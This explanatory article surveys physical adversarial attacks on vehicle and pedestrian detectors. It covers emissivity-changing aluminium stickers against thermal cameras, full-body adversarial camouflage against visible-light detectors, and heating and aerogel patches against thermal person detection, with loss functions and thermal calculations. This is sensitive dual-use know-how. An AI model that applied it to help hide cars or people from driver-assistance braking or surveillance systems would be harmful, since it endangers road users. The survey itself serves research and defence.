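# Infrared adversarial stickers on vehicles: how attacks on thermal cameras differ from visible-light attacks

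## What is an adversarial sticker, and what does a thermal camera see on a car?

In *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (2024), Zhu, Liu and colleagues stuck thin metal film, cut to computed shapes, on two Mercedes-Benz A-Class cars and filmed them with a thermal camera. A neural network that normally finds cars in thermal images missed the two Mercedes in most frames.

Such a piece of film is an infrared adversarial sticker, a physical patch whose shape is calculated to make image-recognition software fail. In machine learning, an "adversarial" input is one that an attacker has designed to make a model err. "Infrared" here means thermal infrared, the radiation with wavelengths of about 8 to 14 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) that objects give off because of their temperature. Anyone walking past can see the film on the car, but the attack targets only the software that processes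 the camera's images.

Researchers first built adversarial stickers for ordinary cameras. They use much of the same computation to design infrared stickers, but the physics of how a sticker appears in the image is different.

### Detectors and how to fool them

A detector is a neural network that takes in an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "car" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Many of these boxes are useless, so the user sets a confidence threshold and the software discards every box below it. Zhu and colleagues set theirs at 0.6, so a small drop in a car's score, from 0.61 to 0.59, is enough to leave the car undetected.

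The predicted box also has to be in the right place. The usual measure is intersection over union, which is the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1, and boxes that do not overlap score 0. If two boxes are the same size but one is shifted sideways by a third of its width, they share two thirds of a box and cover four thirds, which gives 0.5. The minimum score required in the car experiments was also 0.5.

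Most detectors in this literature are general-purpose designs rather than designs made for thermal images. Faster R-CNN, the main target of Zhu and colleagues, first proposes regions that might hold an object and then classifies each one. The YOLO family ("you only look once") predicts boxes and labels in a single pass. Zhu and colleagues took a ready-made Faster R-CNN and trained it further on 7,160 thermal street images from a public collection by the camera maker FLIR. It then reached an average precision of 0.92 for cars on the test images. This score runs from 0 to 1, and both missed cars and false alarms lower it.

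An attacker can create an adversarial example because neural networks are differentiable. For every pixel, the attacker can calculate whether making it slightly darker or brighter would lower the score for "car", then adjust the image in many small steps. In a digital attack, the attacker edits the image file. In a physical attack, such as a sticker, the attacker can change only the object or the scene, and the change must still be effective after the air, lens and sensor have altered the signal.

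Calculating those steps exactly requires access to the network's inner workings, and an attack with that access is called a white-box attack. A black-box attacker lacks it and has to either send the detector trial images and watch the scores, or compute the pattern on another detector and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works against networks it was not made for. Much of the practical threat depends on transfer, since a carmaker has little reason to release its detector's weights. Zhu and colleagues computed their shapes on Faster R-CNN with full access and then tested them unchanged on six other detectors.

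A pattern tuned to a single picture may stop working once the camera moves. The standard remedy is Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which lowers the detector's score on average over many random variations of the picture. The computer looks for the sticker s that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

E[ f( t(s) ) ]

Here t is a random change of view, position or brightness, t(s) is the resulting image of the car with the sticker, f is the detector's confidence that the image contains a car, and E is the average over the random changes. The changes can also represent errors in making and applying the sticker. Zhu and colleagues varied the sticker's outline to imitate cutting errors, its grey value to imitate changes in surface temperature, and its place on the car.

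Researchers measure these attacks by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the detector misses the target. Raising the detector's confidence threshold increases the ASR even if the stickers stay the same, because more cars count as hidden. The ASR also includes cars that the detector would have missed anyway. In one simulated test, YOLOv3, a 2018 member of the YOLO family, missed about a quarter of the cars without stickers. An ASR is therefore hard to interpret without the miss rate for the same cars without stickers.

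### What a thermal camera measures

An ordinary camera records light that the scene reflects. A thermal camera records infrared radiation that objects emit, so it needs no lamp or sunlight. Everything warmer than absolute zero emits this radiation, and emits more of it as it heats up. *Interference Factors and Compensation Methods when Using Infrared Thermography for Temperature Measurement* (Pan, Mo and colleagues, 2025) reviews the underlying laws, including Wien's law. Under that law, the wavelength in micrometres at which a body radiates most strongly is 2,898 divided by its temperature in kelvin. A body at 27 °C (300 kelvin) radiates most strongly at 9.7 micrometres, well inside the 8 to 14 micrometre band.

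Real surfaces emit less thermal radiation than the theoretical maximum, and emissivity is the fraction of that maximum they emit, from 0 to 1. Zhu and colleagues put the emissivity of a car's surface at around 0.8, while that of shiny metals can be near 0.1.

An opaque surface reflects all the radiation it doesn't absorb, so the absorbed and reflected shares add up to 1. Under Kirchhoff's law, the emissivity of a surface in thermal equilibrium equals the share it absorbs. The reflected share is therefore 1 minus the emissivity, which means that an opaque surface with low emissivity reflects most of the radiation that reaches it.

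Put together, this gives the basic equation of thermal imaging for a grey, opaque surface ("grey" meaning that the emissivity is the same at every wavelength). Sova and Kolaříková (2025), in *Thermography Equation*, derive it along these lines:

M = ε σ T⁴ + (1 − ε) σ Tₛ⁴

M is the radiation, in watts, that leaves each square metre of the surface on the side facing the camera. ε is the emissivity of the surface, T is its temperature and Tₛ is the temperature of its surroundings, both in kelvin. σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The first term is the radiation the surface emits, and the second is the radiation it reflects from its surroundings.

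For example, a painted car door at 40 °C with an emissivity of 0.8, in surroundings at 20 °C, emits 436 watts per square metre and reflects 84, for a total of 520. A camera set to treat every surface as a perfect emitter would show the door at about 36 °C. Bare metal at the same 40 °C, with an emissivity of 0.1, emits 55 watts per square metre and reflects 377, so the same camera would show it at roughly 22 °C, 14 degrees colder than the door.

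The temperature a camera infers this way is called the apparent temperature. *VisionSIM* (2026), a simulator for robot cameras, uses the same mechanism to explain why polished metal looks cold: the metal mostly reflects its cooler surroundings. If the surface and its surroundings are at the same temperature, the two terms add up to σT⁴ whatever the emissivity is, and the camera can't tell paint from metal.

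The equation is an approximation because the T⁴ law adds up radiation at all wavelengths, whereas a thermal camera collects only the band from 8 to 14 micrometres, which contains a little over a third of the radiation from a perfect emitter at 300 kelvin. *VisionSIM* still adds an emitted and a reflected part but replaces σT⁴ with the camera's actual response, calculated by integrating Planck's law (the formula for emission at each wavelength) over the wavelengths the sensor detects. The error can be small. For one type of sensor in this band, *Temperature calibration of surface emissivities with an improved thermal image enhancement network* (2025) uses an exponent of 4.09 instead of the textbook 4.

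Other corrections concern the path from surface to pixel. Sova and Kolaříková note that the simple equation gives watts per square metre of surface, while the power landing on one pixel also depends on the geometry of the lens and sensor, so they add a separate factor for it. The air absorbs part of the signal and adds its own radiation. According to *Dual Band Thermal Videography* (2025), the camera's optics and internal parts do too. Even with these corrections, a lower emissivity still pulls the reading away from the surface's true temperature and towards that of the surroundings, which is the effect that matters most for stickers.

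Most commercial thermal cameras use a microbolometer, a sensor made of a grid of tiny membranes, one per pixel. Incoming radiation warms each membrane, and the camera determines the membrane's temperature from its electrical resistance. The membranes take time to respond, so moving hot objects leave a smear in thermal video. *VisionSIM* gives a time constant of 5 to 15 milliseconds, which is the time a membrane needs to get about two thirds of the way to a new temperature.

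### A car in a thermal image

A car gives off heat unevenly, which Zhu and colleagues think is one reason earlier infrared attacks were limited to pedestrians and toy-sized models. *Remote Detection of Idling Cars Using Infrared Imaging and Deep Networks* (2018) puts the inside of a running engine at 600 to 700 °C and its coolant at 90 to 105 °C. A thermal camera sees only the car's outer surface, which stays cooler than both, so a running engine shows up as a bright area on the bonnet, with another at the exhaust. Driving also warms the tyres, and sunshine heats the roof and other panels even when the car has been parked all day.

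Ordinary glass passes very little radiation between 8 and 14 micrometres, so a thermal camera pointed at a car window records the temperature of the pane and whatever it reflects, not the driver or the seats behind it. ABI Research's *Night-Time ADAS Testing* notes that carmakers therefore cannot simply mount a thermal camera behind the windscreen.

The raw image has a single grey channel. In *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling*, Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026) model the grey value as rising with the radiation received. In the street images they examined, the grey values of cars and people changed between a clear day, an overcast day and dusk, but which of the two was brighter stayed the same in most images.

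Thermal cameras also have low resolution. *Automotive Thermal Cameras for Safer ADAS and AEB*, a page by the large thermal camera maker Teledyne FLIR OEM, describes a development kit with a sensor of 640 by 512 pixels, or about 330,000. By comparison, *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a drone-mounted visible-light polarisation camera with about five million pixels.

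A car can also lose contrast with the road without any attack. This happens when the two reach the same apparent temperature, an effect known as thermal crossover. *Assessing thermal imagery integration into object detection methods* (2022) describes tests on drone footage of highway traffic in Virginia. Models that used only thermal images did worst, which the paper tentatively attributes to a combination of low resolution and warm asphalt. Detectors have improved since then, but a better network cannot recover contrast that did not reach the sensor.

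A thermal detector therefore has little to use beyond outlines and some bright and dark areas. This probably helps an attacker, since one plain dark patch changes a good part of that information. It also gives the attacker very few design options. A sticker for ordinary cameras can use any colour and a fine texture, but the film on the Mercedes appears in roughly one shade of grey, so the attacker has to rely on its outline.

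### Thermal and near infrared

The word "infrared" also covers radiation unrelated to a car's warmth. *Emergent Visual Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) places near infrared at 0.7 to 1.4 micrometres, just beyond red light, and thermal infrared at 8 to 14. A near-infrared camera records sunlight or lamplight reflected by the scene, much as a normal camera does. Ordinary camera chips pick up near infrared too, unless a filter blocks it. To record both types of infrared, the drone used by Wang and colleagues needs a multispectral camera, which covers 0.665 to 0.96 micrometres, and a separate thermal camera.

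In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) shone near-infrared light through a printed film onto traffic signs. Ordinary cameras recorded a pattern that people couldn't see, and the software misread the signs. The attack relies on ordinary cameras recording reflected light, so its success rates are not evidence about thermal detection of cars.

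### Where thermal detectors are in use

Cars use thermal cameras mainly to find people and animals at night. On 5 January, Teledyne FLIR OEM (2026) announced Tura, a thermal camera for night vision, driver assistance and autonomous vehicles. The company describes it as the first to meet ASIL-B, an automotive functional safety grade. In *Build Safer, Smarter Vehicles with Thermal Cameras to Meet AEB Standards*, the company claims that nearly a million passenger vehicles have its thermal sensor. Its main argument there for thermal cameras is their use in automatic emergency braking for pedestrians.

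Market analysts are less enthusiastic. TechInsights' *Low-Light Pedestrian AEB, But Only One Night Vision A Possibility, TriEye SEDAR* (2025) states that night vision has failed to interest carmakers, who prefer a normal windscreen camera with radar. ABI Research adds that the thermal cameras in cars mostly feed a night-vision display for the driver and have little connection to active safety systems. Both accounts can be true, because a million vehicles is a small number in an industry that builds tens of millions every year. The effect of a sticker depends on how the camera is used. If the sticker stops the system from drawing a box around a car, the driver can still see the car on the display, but a braking system that relies on the box will miss it.

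Zhao and colleagues name autonomous driving, security surveillance and remote sensing as fields that use infrared images. Wang and colleagues address security and military reconnaissance. They run detectors on board a drone to find vehicles deliberately hidden under nets, special coatings or thermal insulation. Each vehicle covers between 0.0139 and 0.0305 percent of the image area, which would be about 46 to 100 pixels in an image of 640 by 512 pixels.

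The motive for hiding a car is also clearest in reconnaissance. An army benefits from hiding its vehicles from a drone, while a driver who makes a car invisible to other cars' braking systems mostly endangers the people inside it. Wang and colleagues expect such hiding, so they combine the thermal camera with multispectral and polarisation cameras because they reason that no camouflage can suppress heat, reflectance and polarisation all at once.

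## How do visible-light stickers make a detector miss a car?

A visible-light sticker changes the light a car reflects. A printed sheet can carry many small coloured areas, which a computer adjusts one by one until the detector misses the car. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) write in *Thermal Topology Collapse* that such attacks depend partly on the freedom to vary colour contrast and fine texture.

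For cars, researchers have largely moved from single stickers to patterns that cover most of the bodywork, which they call adversarial camouflage, because a camera on the right side of the car can't see a sticker on the left door. In most experiments, the camouflage still consists of printed sheets stuck to the body.

### From a 3D model to a printed sheet

The calculation is easiest to follow in *FCA*, short for Full-coverage Camouflage Attack (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021). It starts from a computer model of a car, which consists of a mesh of small flat faces that gives the shape and a texture that gives the colours. The attacker changes only the texture.

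The training set holds 12,500 pictures of a car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, taken from many angles and distances. For each picture the program knows the camera's position. A renderer (software that turns a 3D model into a flat image) draws the car with its current texture from that same position, and the program pastes the drawing over the original car:

I′ = m · O + (1 − m) · I

Here I is the street picture, O is the newly drawn car, and m is a mask that equals 1 on the car's pixels and 0 everywhere else. The result, I′, is the same picture with the camouflaged car in it.

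YOLOv3 then processes I′, and the program computes a loss, a single number that is high when the detector finds the car:

L = 0.05 L_IoU + L_obj + 0.5 L_cls + L_smooth

L_IoU measures how well the predicted box overlaps the true one. L_obj is the detector's confidence that the box contains any object, and L_cls is the probability the detector gives to "car". L_smooth adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages a speckled pattern.

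To lower L, the program has to know how L responds to each colour in the texture T. By the chain rule, that is a product of two factors:

∂L/∂T = ∂L/∂I′ × ∂I′/∂T

The detector supplies ∂L/∂I′, just as in a digital attack. The renderer supplies ∂I′/∂T, which is how much each pixel changes when one part of the texture changes colour. The program shifts all the colours slightly in the direction that lowers L, then repeats this with the next pictures. Wang, Jiang and colleagues started from random colours and went through the training set five times.

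For the physical test, the researchers printed the pattern on an office colour laser printer, cut it out and stuck it on a toy car. They then took 144 photographs with a phone, from eight directions, at three distances and in three surroundings. YOLOv5 detected the plain toy in every photograph and the camouflaged one in 65 percent of them. For Mask R-CNN, a relative of Faster R-CNN, the detection rate fell from 97 to 29 percent. Both results show the attack transferring to other detectors, because the researchers used only YOLOv3 to compute the pattern.

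### From CAMOU to ACTIVE, 2019 to 2023

Early researchers could not easily compute ∂I′/∂T because realistic simulators run on game engines, which output an image but not how each pixel depends on the texture. Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CAMOU*, trained a neural network to predict how the detector would score a car with a given pattern in the simulator. They alternated between training this network and searching for the pattern with the lowest predicted score. Wu, Ning and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator*, used a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients and repeatedly recombines and alters the most successful of many trial patterns.

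*ACTIVE* (Suryanto, Kim and colleagues, 2023) later tested both patterns on cars in CARLA, along with some patterns that nobody had optimised. YOLOv3's average precision was 91 percent on plain cars, 70 percent with random colours, 60 percent with a naive camouflage pattern, 59 percent with CAMOU and 58 percent with the genetic algorithm's pattern. Covering the car with an unoptimised busy pattern therefore produced nearly all of the effect, so a study that compares its camouflage only with plain paint will overstate how much the optimisation contributed.

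Differentiable renderers removed the obstacle, since they calculate ∂I′/∂T directly, and attention turned to transfer. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Dual Attention Suppression Attack*, assumed that different networks rely on similar parts of an object. They computed an attention map, a heat map of how much each region of the picture contributes to the label, and designed a loss that breaks up its hot regions:

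L_d = (1/K) Σ G_k / (N − N_k)

K is the number of connected hot regions, G_k is the total heat in region k, N_k is the number of pixels in it, and N is the number of pixels in the whole map. The loss falls when a region cools or shrinks.

The attention-based pattern covered only the roof, bonnet and doors, and FCA was designed to fix this partial coverage. In the toy-car test, YOLOv5 still detected the car with the attention-based pattern in every photograph. When Wang, Jiang and colleagues extended that pattern over the full body, YOLOv5's score hardly changed (94 percent), but Mask R-CNN's fell from 68 to 46 percent. Coverage therefore explains part of FCA's advantage, and its different loss function probably explains much of the rest.

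FCA's weakness is that its renderer draws the car without shadows or reflections from the street. *DTA*, the Differentiable Transformation Attack (Suryanto, Kim and colleagues, 2022), trains a neural network to copy the game engine's rendering. The network receives the engine's image of a car in one flat colour, extracts the effects of light, shadow and material, and applies them to a new texture by adding, subtracting and multiplying. Because the copy is a neural network, it provides the gradient that the engine lacks.

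Much the same team designed ACTIVE to make one pattern work on many cars and detectors. A conventional texture fits only the car model it was drawn for, so they projected a repeating pattern onto the body from three directions (triplanar mapping). They optimised it on five simulated car models and tested it on five others. The loss also covers every class the detector can output, because lowering only the score for "car" may leave a box labelled "truck", which would still trigger a braking system.

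In ACTIVE, Suryanto and colleagues compared each pattern as rendered by its own method with the same pattern on a car in the game engine, with realistic reflections. For FCA, the average precision of YOLOv3 rose from 52 percent in the original rendering to 92 percent in the engine, close to the 99.6 percent for a plain car. It rose from 17 to 42 percent for DTA and from 1 to 7 percent for ACTIVE. Reflections on the simulated metallic paint had hidden most of the FCA pattern. This is consistent with FCA's toy-car result, since printed paper on a toy probably reflects far less than car paint.

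They also wrapped the pattern around a 1:10-scale, 3D-printed Tesla Model 3. Detection fell from 91 to 9 percent with YOLOv3, the model they had used to compute the pattern, but only from 95 to 49 percent with the newer YOLOv7.

### The strongest camouflage since 2025

Later work mostly improves the renderer or the way the computer chooses its training views. *RAUCA* (2024) introduced training pictures in varied weather. *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) extended it with a renderer that models light and weather while placing the texture accurately. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) combined a renderer that supplies gradients with one that simulates light more faithfully. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration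 and Regularization* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adjusted the gradients, because different views can pull the same part of the texture towards different colours.

*R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) has the best simulated results. It replaces the hand-made 3D car with one reconstructed from photographs using 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents an object as many soft, semi-transparent blobs, each with a position, size, orientation, opacity and colour. To draw a picture, the program projects the blobs onto the image plane and blends them. This process is fast and differentiable, and the resulting images closely resemble the photographs.

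However, in standard splatting each blob may have a different colour from each direction, so the optimiser can give the car one pattern from the left and another from the front, which no printed sheet can do. Lou and colleagues instead store each blob's own colour, called albedo, along with its roughness and metallic quality, and calculate the lighting separately. The attack changes only the albedo, so it can test one pattern under many kinds of light, while a second network adjusts the background to match.

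They also changed the averaging. Expectation over Transformation lowers the detector's average score, and an average can look good while the attack fails completely from a few directions. Lou and colleagues found that several older methods failed in much the same regions, which they attribute to the car's shape and to the parts left bare. So they divided the combinations of angle, distance and lighting into bins and kept a difficulty score s for each one, based on how well the detector had recently done there. The chance of training on bin i is

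P(i) = exp(s_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/τ)

where τ sets how strongly the program favours hard cases. With τ = 1, the value they used, a bin with a score one point higher comes up about 2.7 times as often.

The simulated test used 4,320 images per method, covering six kinds of weather, four distances from 5 to 20 metres, ten pitch angles from level to straight overhead, and 18 directions around the car. Across six detectors, average precision fell from 0.61 for the plain car to 0.07 for R-PGA, compared with 0.13 for the next-best method, the extended RAUCA. Removing either part of R-PGA weakened the attack: average precision rose to 0.13 without the relightable model and to 0.10 without the focus on hard cases.

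The starting value of 0.61 is low, probably because the test includes fog, darkness and views from directly above. Two larger and more capable detectors, which Lou and colleagues call foundation models, did much better. DINO scored 0.90 on plain cars and 0.74 on camouflaged ones, and GLIP scored 0.94 and 0.67. The pattern, which was computed on the older YOLOv3, weakened both detectors but left most of their performance intact.

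For the physical test, Lou and colleagues printed the patterns as stickers for a 1:24 model of an Audi Q5 and took about 1,200 photographs per method in three levels of light. Their pattern lowered YOLOv3's average precision from 0.91 to 0.28. They describe the extended RAUCA, at 0.35, as the closest competitor, but the three-year-old ACTIVE was closer in their results, at 0.33. Their lead in the physical test is about 0.04, much less impressive than their lead in simulation.

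The photographs were taken at pitch angles of 30 and 60 degrees, closer to the view from a lamp post or a drone than from another car. They were taken from 20 to 50 centimetres away, which corresponds to about 5 to 12 metres at full size. The physical test used only YOLOv3, so it doesn't show how well the printed stickers work against other detectors.

A second recent experiment, reported in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026), did test transfer on a model, using matte film on a 1:18 factory-made car. The attack success rates were 73 percent against convolutional detectors (the older and still common design) and 71 percent against vision transformers. These rates were lower than in simulation, which the paper attributes to differences between CARLA's scenes and the places where the photographs were taken. In simulation,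 a pattern made for an SUV also worked on a sports car and a minibus.

All the printed patterns described here were tested on model cars. Wang, Jiang and colleagues said they used a toy because of limited funds and conditions. Results also vary between tests on model cars. ACTIVE reduced YOLOv3's score to 0.09 in its creators' test but only to 0.33 in the test by Lou and colleagues, which used a different model car, camera positions and lighting. A full-size car adds large curved panels, clear lacquer and reflections of the sky. The infrared experiment on the two Mercedes is more direct evidence of how stickers perform on full-size cars, although its stickers are much simpler.

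### Printing, sunlight, glare and darkness

*Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023), a review of 94 attacks, lists changes of shape, changing light and the limits of the camera as the main difficulties in moving an attack from the computer to the physical world. A coloured pattern can already change when it is printed, because a printer cannot reproduce every colour a screen can show. Researchers can account for this by adding a term to the loss, the non-printability score, that measures how far each colour in the texture is from the nearest printable one. FCA and R-PGA do not include this term in their losses, so their patterns may change somewhat in printing.

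Lighting then changes how the sticker looks. A matt surface reflects a fixed fraction of the light that falls on it, called its albedo. In even light, a printed square that reflects 80 percent looks four times as bright as one that reflects 20 percent. If a shadow covers only one of them, that ratio changes, and the detector receives a pattern that the attacker didn't compute. The colour of the light matters too, because a blue area reflects little in the orange light of a low sun.

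Glare weakens the pattern more, because a glossy surface adds a mirror-like reflection on top of it. If the even light has a strength of 1 and the reflection adds 2 to both squares, their brightnesses rise from 0.2 and 0.8 to 2.2 and 2.8, and the ratio between them falls from 4 to about 1.3. This effect ruined the FCA pattern in the game engine. Matte film reduces it, but the attacker has to accept a car that looks matte.

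Overexposure can also erase parts of the pattern. A camera has a maximum pixel value, and every area bright enough to reach it comes out the same white. At twice the correct exposure time, squares that reflect 60 and 80 percent of the light may both reach that maximum and lose the contrast between them. Suryanto and colleagues partly accounted for this in ACTIVE by randomly changing brightness and contrast during the optimisation.

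The model-car test by Lou and colleagues shows how much the light level matters. These are the average precisions of YOLOv3, so a lower number means a more successful attack:

| Pattern on the 1:24 car | Strong light | Normal light | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| DTA | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Gradient calibration | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| ACTIVE | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
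| Extended RAUCA | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| R-PGA | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

The detector found the plain car equally well at all three light levels, so the differences come from the patterns. Every optimised pattern did worst in low light. Gradient calibration weakened the most, from nearly as good as the best pattern in normal light to almost useless in low light. Among the patterns that worked well, ACTIVE varied the least, while YOLOv3's score on R-PGA doubled from normal to low light.

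The pattern stops working in full darkness because it has no light to reflect. An ordinary camera also records little of the car then, so there may be no detection to prevent until headlights or street lamps light the car. Thermal cameras are most useful in these conditions, and a printed colour pattern is not designed to affect them.

### How conspicuous the pattern is

A car covered in bright patches may escape the detector but still attract attention on the street. This may not matter for a parked car that only has to avoid automatic counting, but a human guard watching the same video would notice the patches at once. DTA produced a colourful mosaic, while ACTIVE's pattern looks more like graffiti, though Suryanto and colleagues concede that it is still abstract.

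Making a pattern less conspicuous usually makes it less effective. The smoothness term in FCA reduced the attack success rate against YOLOv5 only slightly, from 88.6 to 87.7 percent, counting only cars that the detector had found before the camouflage. ACTIVE has a further term that pulls the colours towards those most common in the background. Adding it to the smooth version raised YOLOv3's average precision from 20 to 28 percent, so the detector found noticeably more of the cars.

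Wang, Liu and colleagues tried to make the attack look like ordinary car decoration. They started with a normal picture, such as one an owner might paint on a car, and penalised changes to it, especially along its edges. But keeping the pattern close to the original picture limits what the optimiser can change. In the comparison in ACTIVE, YOLOv3 still scored 89 percent against this attack, and random colours lowered its score more.

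*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) camouflages a car by editing a photograph so that the car resembles its surroundings or objects in the scene. According to the paper, this makes the camouflage harder for people to notice. But the method does not explicitly model the car's 3D shape, its material or changes in viewpoint. A pattern that blends into one photograph may also stand out when the car is somewhere else.

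## How can a thin sticker change a car's thermal image?

The printed patterns that fool ordinary cameras barely show in a thermal image. At a given temperature, most paints and inks emit about the same amount of thermal radiation whatever their colour, although dark colours get warmer in the sun. To make a pattern visible to a thermal camera, an attacker has to change how much thermal radiation leaves each part of the car.

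An attacker can rarely control the surroundings that the car reflects, so the main options are to change the surface's temperature or its emissivity. *Controlling thermal emission with metasurfaces and its applications* (Chu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) names the same two quantities as the ones to adjust.

The first infrared attacks, nearly all of which targeted software that finds pedestrians, changed the temperature, while the stickers on the two Mercedes changed the emissivity. Xiaopei Zhu led both the Mercedes study and two of the earlier temperature studies.

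### Heating, cooling and insulating

In *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021) first computed a patch pixel by pixel, as for an ordinary camera. The patch worked well in simulation, but it consisted of fine grey noise, and a printer cannot reproduce such a pattern as temperatures. They instead used small light bulbs, which have a simple, predictable thermal image, mounted on a square of cardboard 35 centimetres wide that a person holds in front of the body.

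In a thermal image, each bulb appears as a round spot that fades outwards along a bell curve:

g = s · exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here g is the extra brightness at a distance d from the bulb's centre, s is the extra brightness at the centre, and σ is the width of the spot. The researchers measured s and σ on a real bulb and kept them fixed, so the computer could only move the centres. At a distance of σ, the extra brightness is still 61 percent of its value at the centre, so a bulb can't produce a sharp edge.

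In simulation, a pattern of 22 spots lowered the average precision of YOLOv3 by 64 percent. In real videos, taken from 3 to 15 metres away, a board with the pattern lowered it by 34 percent and a blank board of the same size by 15 percent. Nearly half of the effect therefore came from the board itself, probably because it covers part of the body.

The board only works from the front. *Infrared Invisible Clothing* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2022) replaced it with a shirt partly covered in aerogel, a light, porous solid that conducts heat very poorly. Less body heat gets through the aerogel, so the covered squares look dark to the camera and form a pattern like a QR code. The shirt lowered YOLOv3's average precision by 65 percent, compared with 28 percent for a shirt with a random pattern and 23 percent for one insulated all over.

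Of the three shirts, the fully insulated one blocked the most heat but had the least effect, presumably because its wearer still has the outline of a person, only darker. Traditional thermal camouflage is designed to reduce the total heat signal, whereas the adversarial shirt depends on where the dark areas are.

In *HOTCOLD Block*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) sought a less conspicuous attack, using warming and cooling pastes that people can wear under their clothes. The warming paste averages 53 °C for six hours, and the cooling paste can hold 24 °C for four. Each appears in the image as a plain bright or dark block. At one and two metres, the blocks hid over 90 percent of the people whom the detector had found without them, but farther away they hid only around 34 percent. The camera had just 160 by 120 pixels, and the researchers think the blocks lost their shape at a distance. In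 simulation, the attack also stopped working when a block had nearly the same grey value as the body around it.

Aerogel patches also work without a whole garment. *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (2023) reports that the area under such a patch appears as an almost uniform grey, so a simulation can paint it in one shade. According to Zhu and colleagues in the Mercedes study, this was one of only two earlier infrared attacks tried on cars, and both used model cars. The 2023 paper also says aerogel has low emissivity, so a patch may change the image both by insulating the surface and by emitting less infrared itself.

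In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a newer aerogel garment, an ordinary-looking coat with 36 small squares of aerogel on the inside. The detector YOLOv9 missed 80 percent of the people wearing it indoors and 77 percent outdoors, compared with 27 and 23 percent when the squares were placed at random. Adding squares helped only up to a point, which fits the weak result of the fully insulated shirt. In simulation, the success rate rose from 22 percent with 6 squares to 86 percent with 36, but was 84 percent with 60.

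Heat flow is probably a better explanation for the visibility of the hidden squares than the paper's explanation, the penetrating ability of infrared imaging. The cloth over an insulating square stays cooler than the cloth around it, and the camera records the temperature of the cloth.

### Why heat produces blurred and unsteady patterns

*AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of military camouflage, lists the drawbacks of making patterns with heat. The heat spreads sideways and blurs the edges, the air carries some of it away, the temperature drifts, and the power supply runs down.

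Sideways spreading would be a particular problem on a car, because sheet metal conducts heat well. Suppose a heater warms one part of a panel. As the heat flows along the metal, the panel loses some of it to the air, and the extra temperature falls with the distance x from the heater's edge:

ΔT(x) = ΔT₀ · exp(−x / L), where L = √(k d / h)

ΔT₀ is the extra temperature at the edge, k is the heat conductivity of the metal, d is its thickness, and h is the heat lost to the air in watts per square metre for each degree of difference. For a steel panel 0.8 millimetres thick, reasonable values are k = 50 watts per metre per kelvin and h = 10. L is then about 6 centimetres, so more than a third of the extra warmth remains 6 centimetres outside the intended edge. Any corners or notches in a computed shape would blur into a rounded patch. Cloth and cardboard conduct far less heat, so people were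 easier targets for this kind of attack.

Insulation spreads less heat sideways, but its effect depends on the weather. Once the temperatures have settled, the outer surface of an insulating layer over a warm body has the temperature

T_surface = T_air + (T_body − T_air) / (1 + hR)

where R is the layer's resistance to heat flow. As an illustration, take skin at 33 °C, a thick aerogel patch with hR = 3 and ordinary cloth with hR = 0.25. In air at 20 °C, the outside of the patch is at about 23 °C and the cloth at 30 °C, a clear difference of 7 degrees. In air at 30 °C, the patch is at 31 °C and the cloth at 32 °C, and the pattern has nearly gone. Zhu and colleagues make the same observation about their coat, whose pattern becomes indistinct when the air is hotter than about 30 °C. Wind changes h and therefore all of these temperatures.

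The coat's success rate also fell slightly over five hours of filming, from 83 to 78 percent. That is still better than a paste that stops cooling after four hours, but a pattern on a parked car may need to last for weeks.

### A film that changes the emissivity

The aluminium film on the Mercedes has no power supply, and at 0.08 millimetres thick it is far too thin to insulate the panel beneath it. If 100 watts flowed through each square metre of the film, the temperature would drop by less than a ten-thousandth of a degree across the metal, and a layer of glue would add only a few hundredths of a degree. The film therefore takes on the panel's temperature.

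An aluminium sticker lowers the emissivity of the car's surface from around 0.8 to around 0.1. The change is sharp at the cut edge because emissivity is a property of the surface material and can't spread into the paint next to it. Only the camera's limited resolution blurs the edge in the image. According to Zhu and colleagues, Kim and colleagues had already used a board of materials with different emissivities against person detectors in 2022.

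The emissivity of 0.8 that Zhu and colleagues give for a car surface "typically made of steel" is probably a little low for a clean painted car. A thermal camera sees the paint and lacquer, not the steel, which emits much less when bare and polished. Reference tables put most paints at about 0.9 or slightly higher. The difference hardly matters, as the following example shows.

Suppose the painted body and the film are both at 300 kelvin (27 °C) and the surroundings are at 290 kelvin. By the equation of thermal imaging, the radiation leaving the body is proportional to

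0.8 × 300⁴ + 0.2 × 290⁴ = 7.89 × 10⁹

A perfect emitter would have to be at 298 kelvin to send out that much, so this is the body's apparent temperature. For the film, the sum is

0.1 × 300⁴ + 0.9 × 290⁴ = 7.18 × 10⁹

which corresponds to 291 kelvin. The film appears 7 degrees colder than the paint beside it, although a thermometer would show the same temperature on both. If the paint's emissivity were 0.9, the difference would be 8 degrees.

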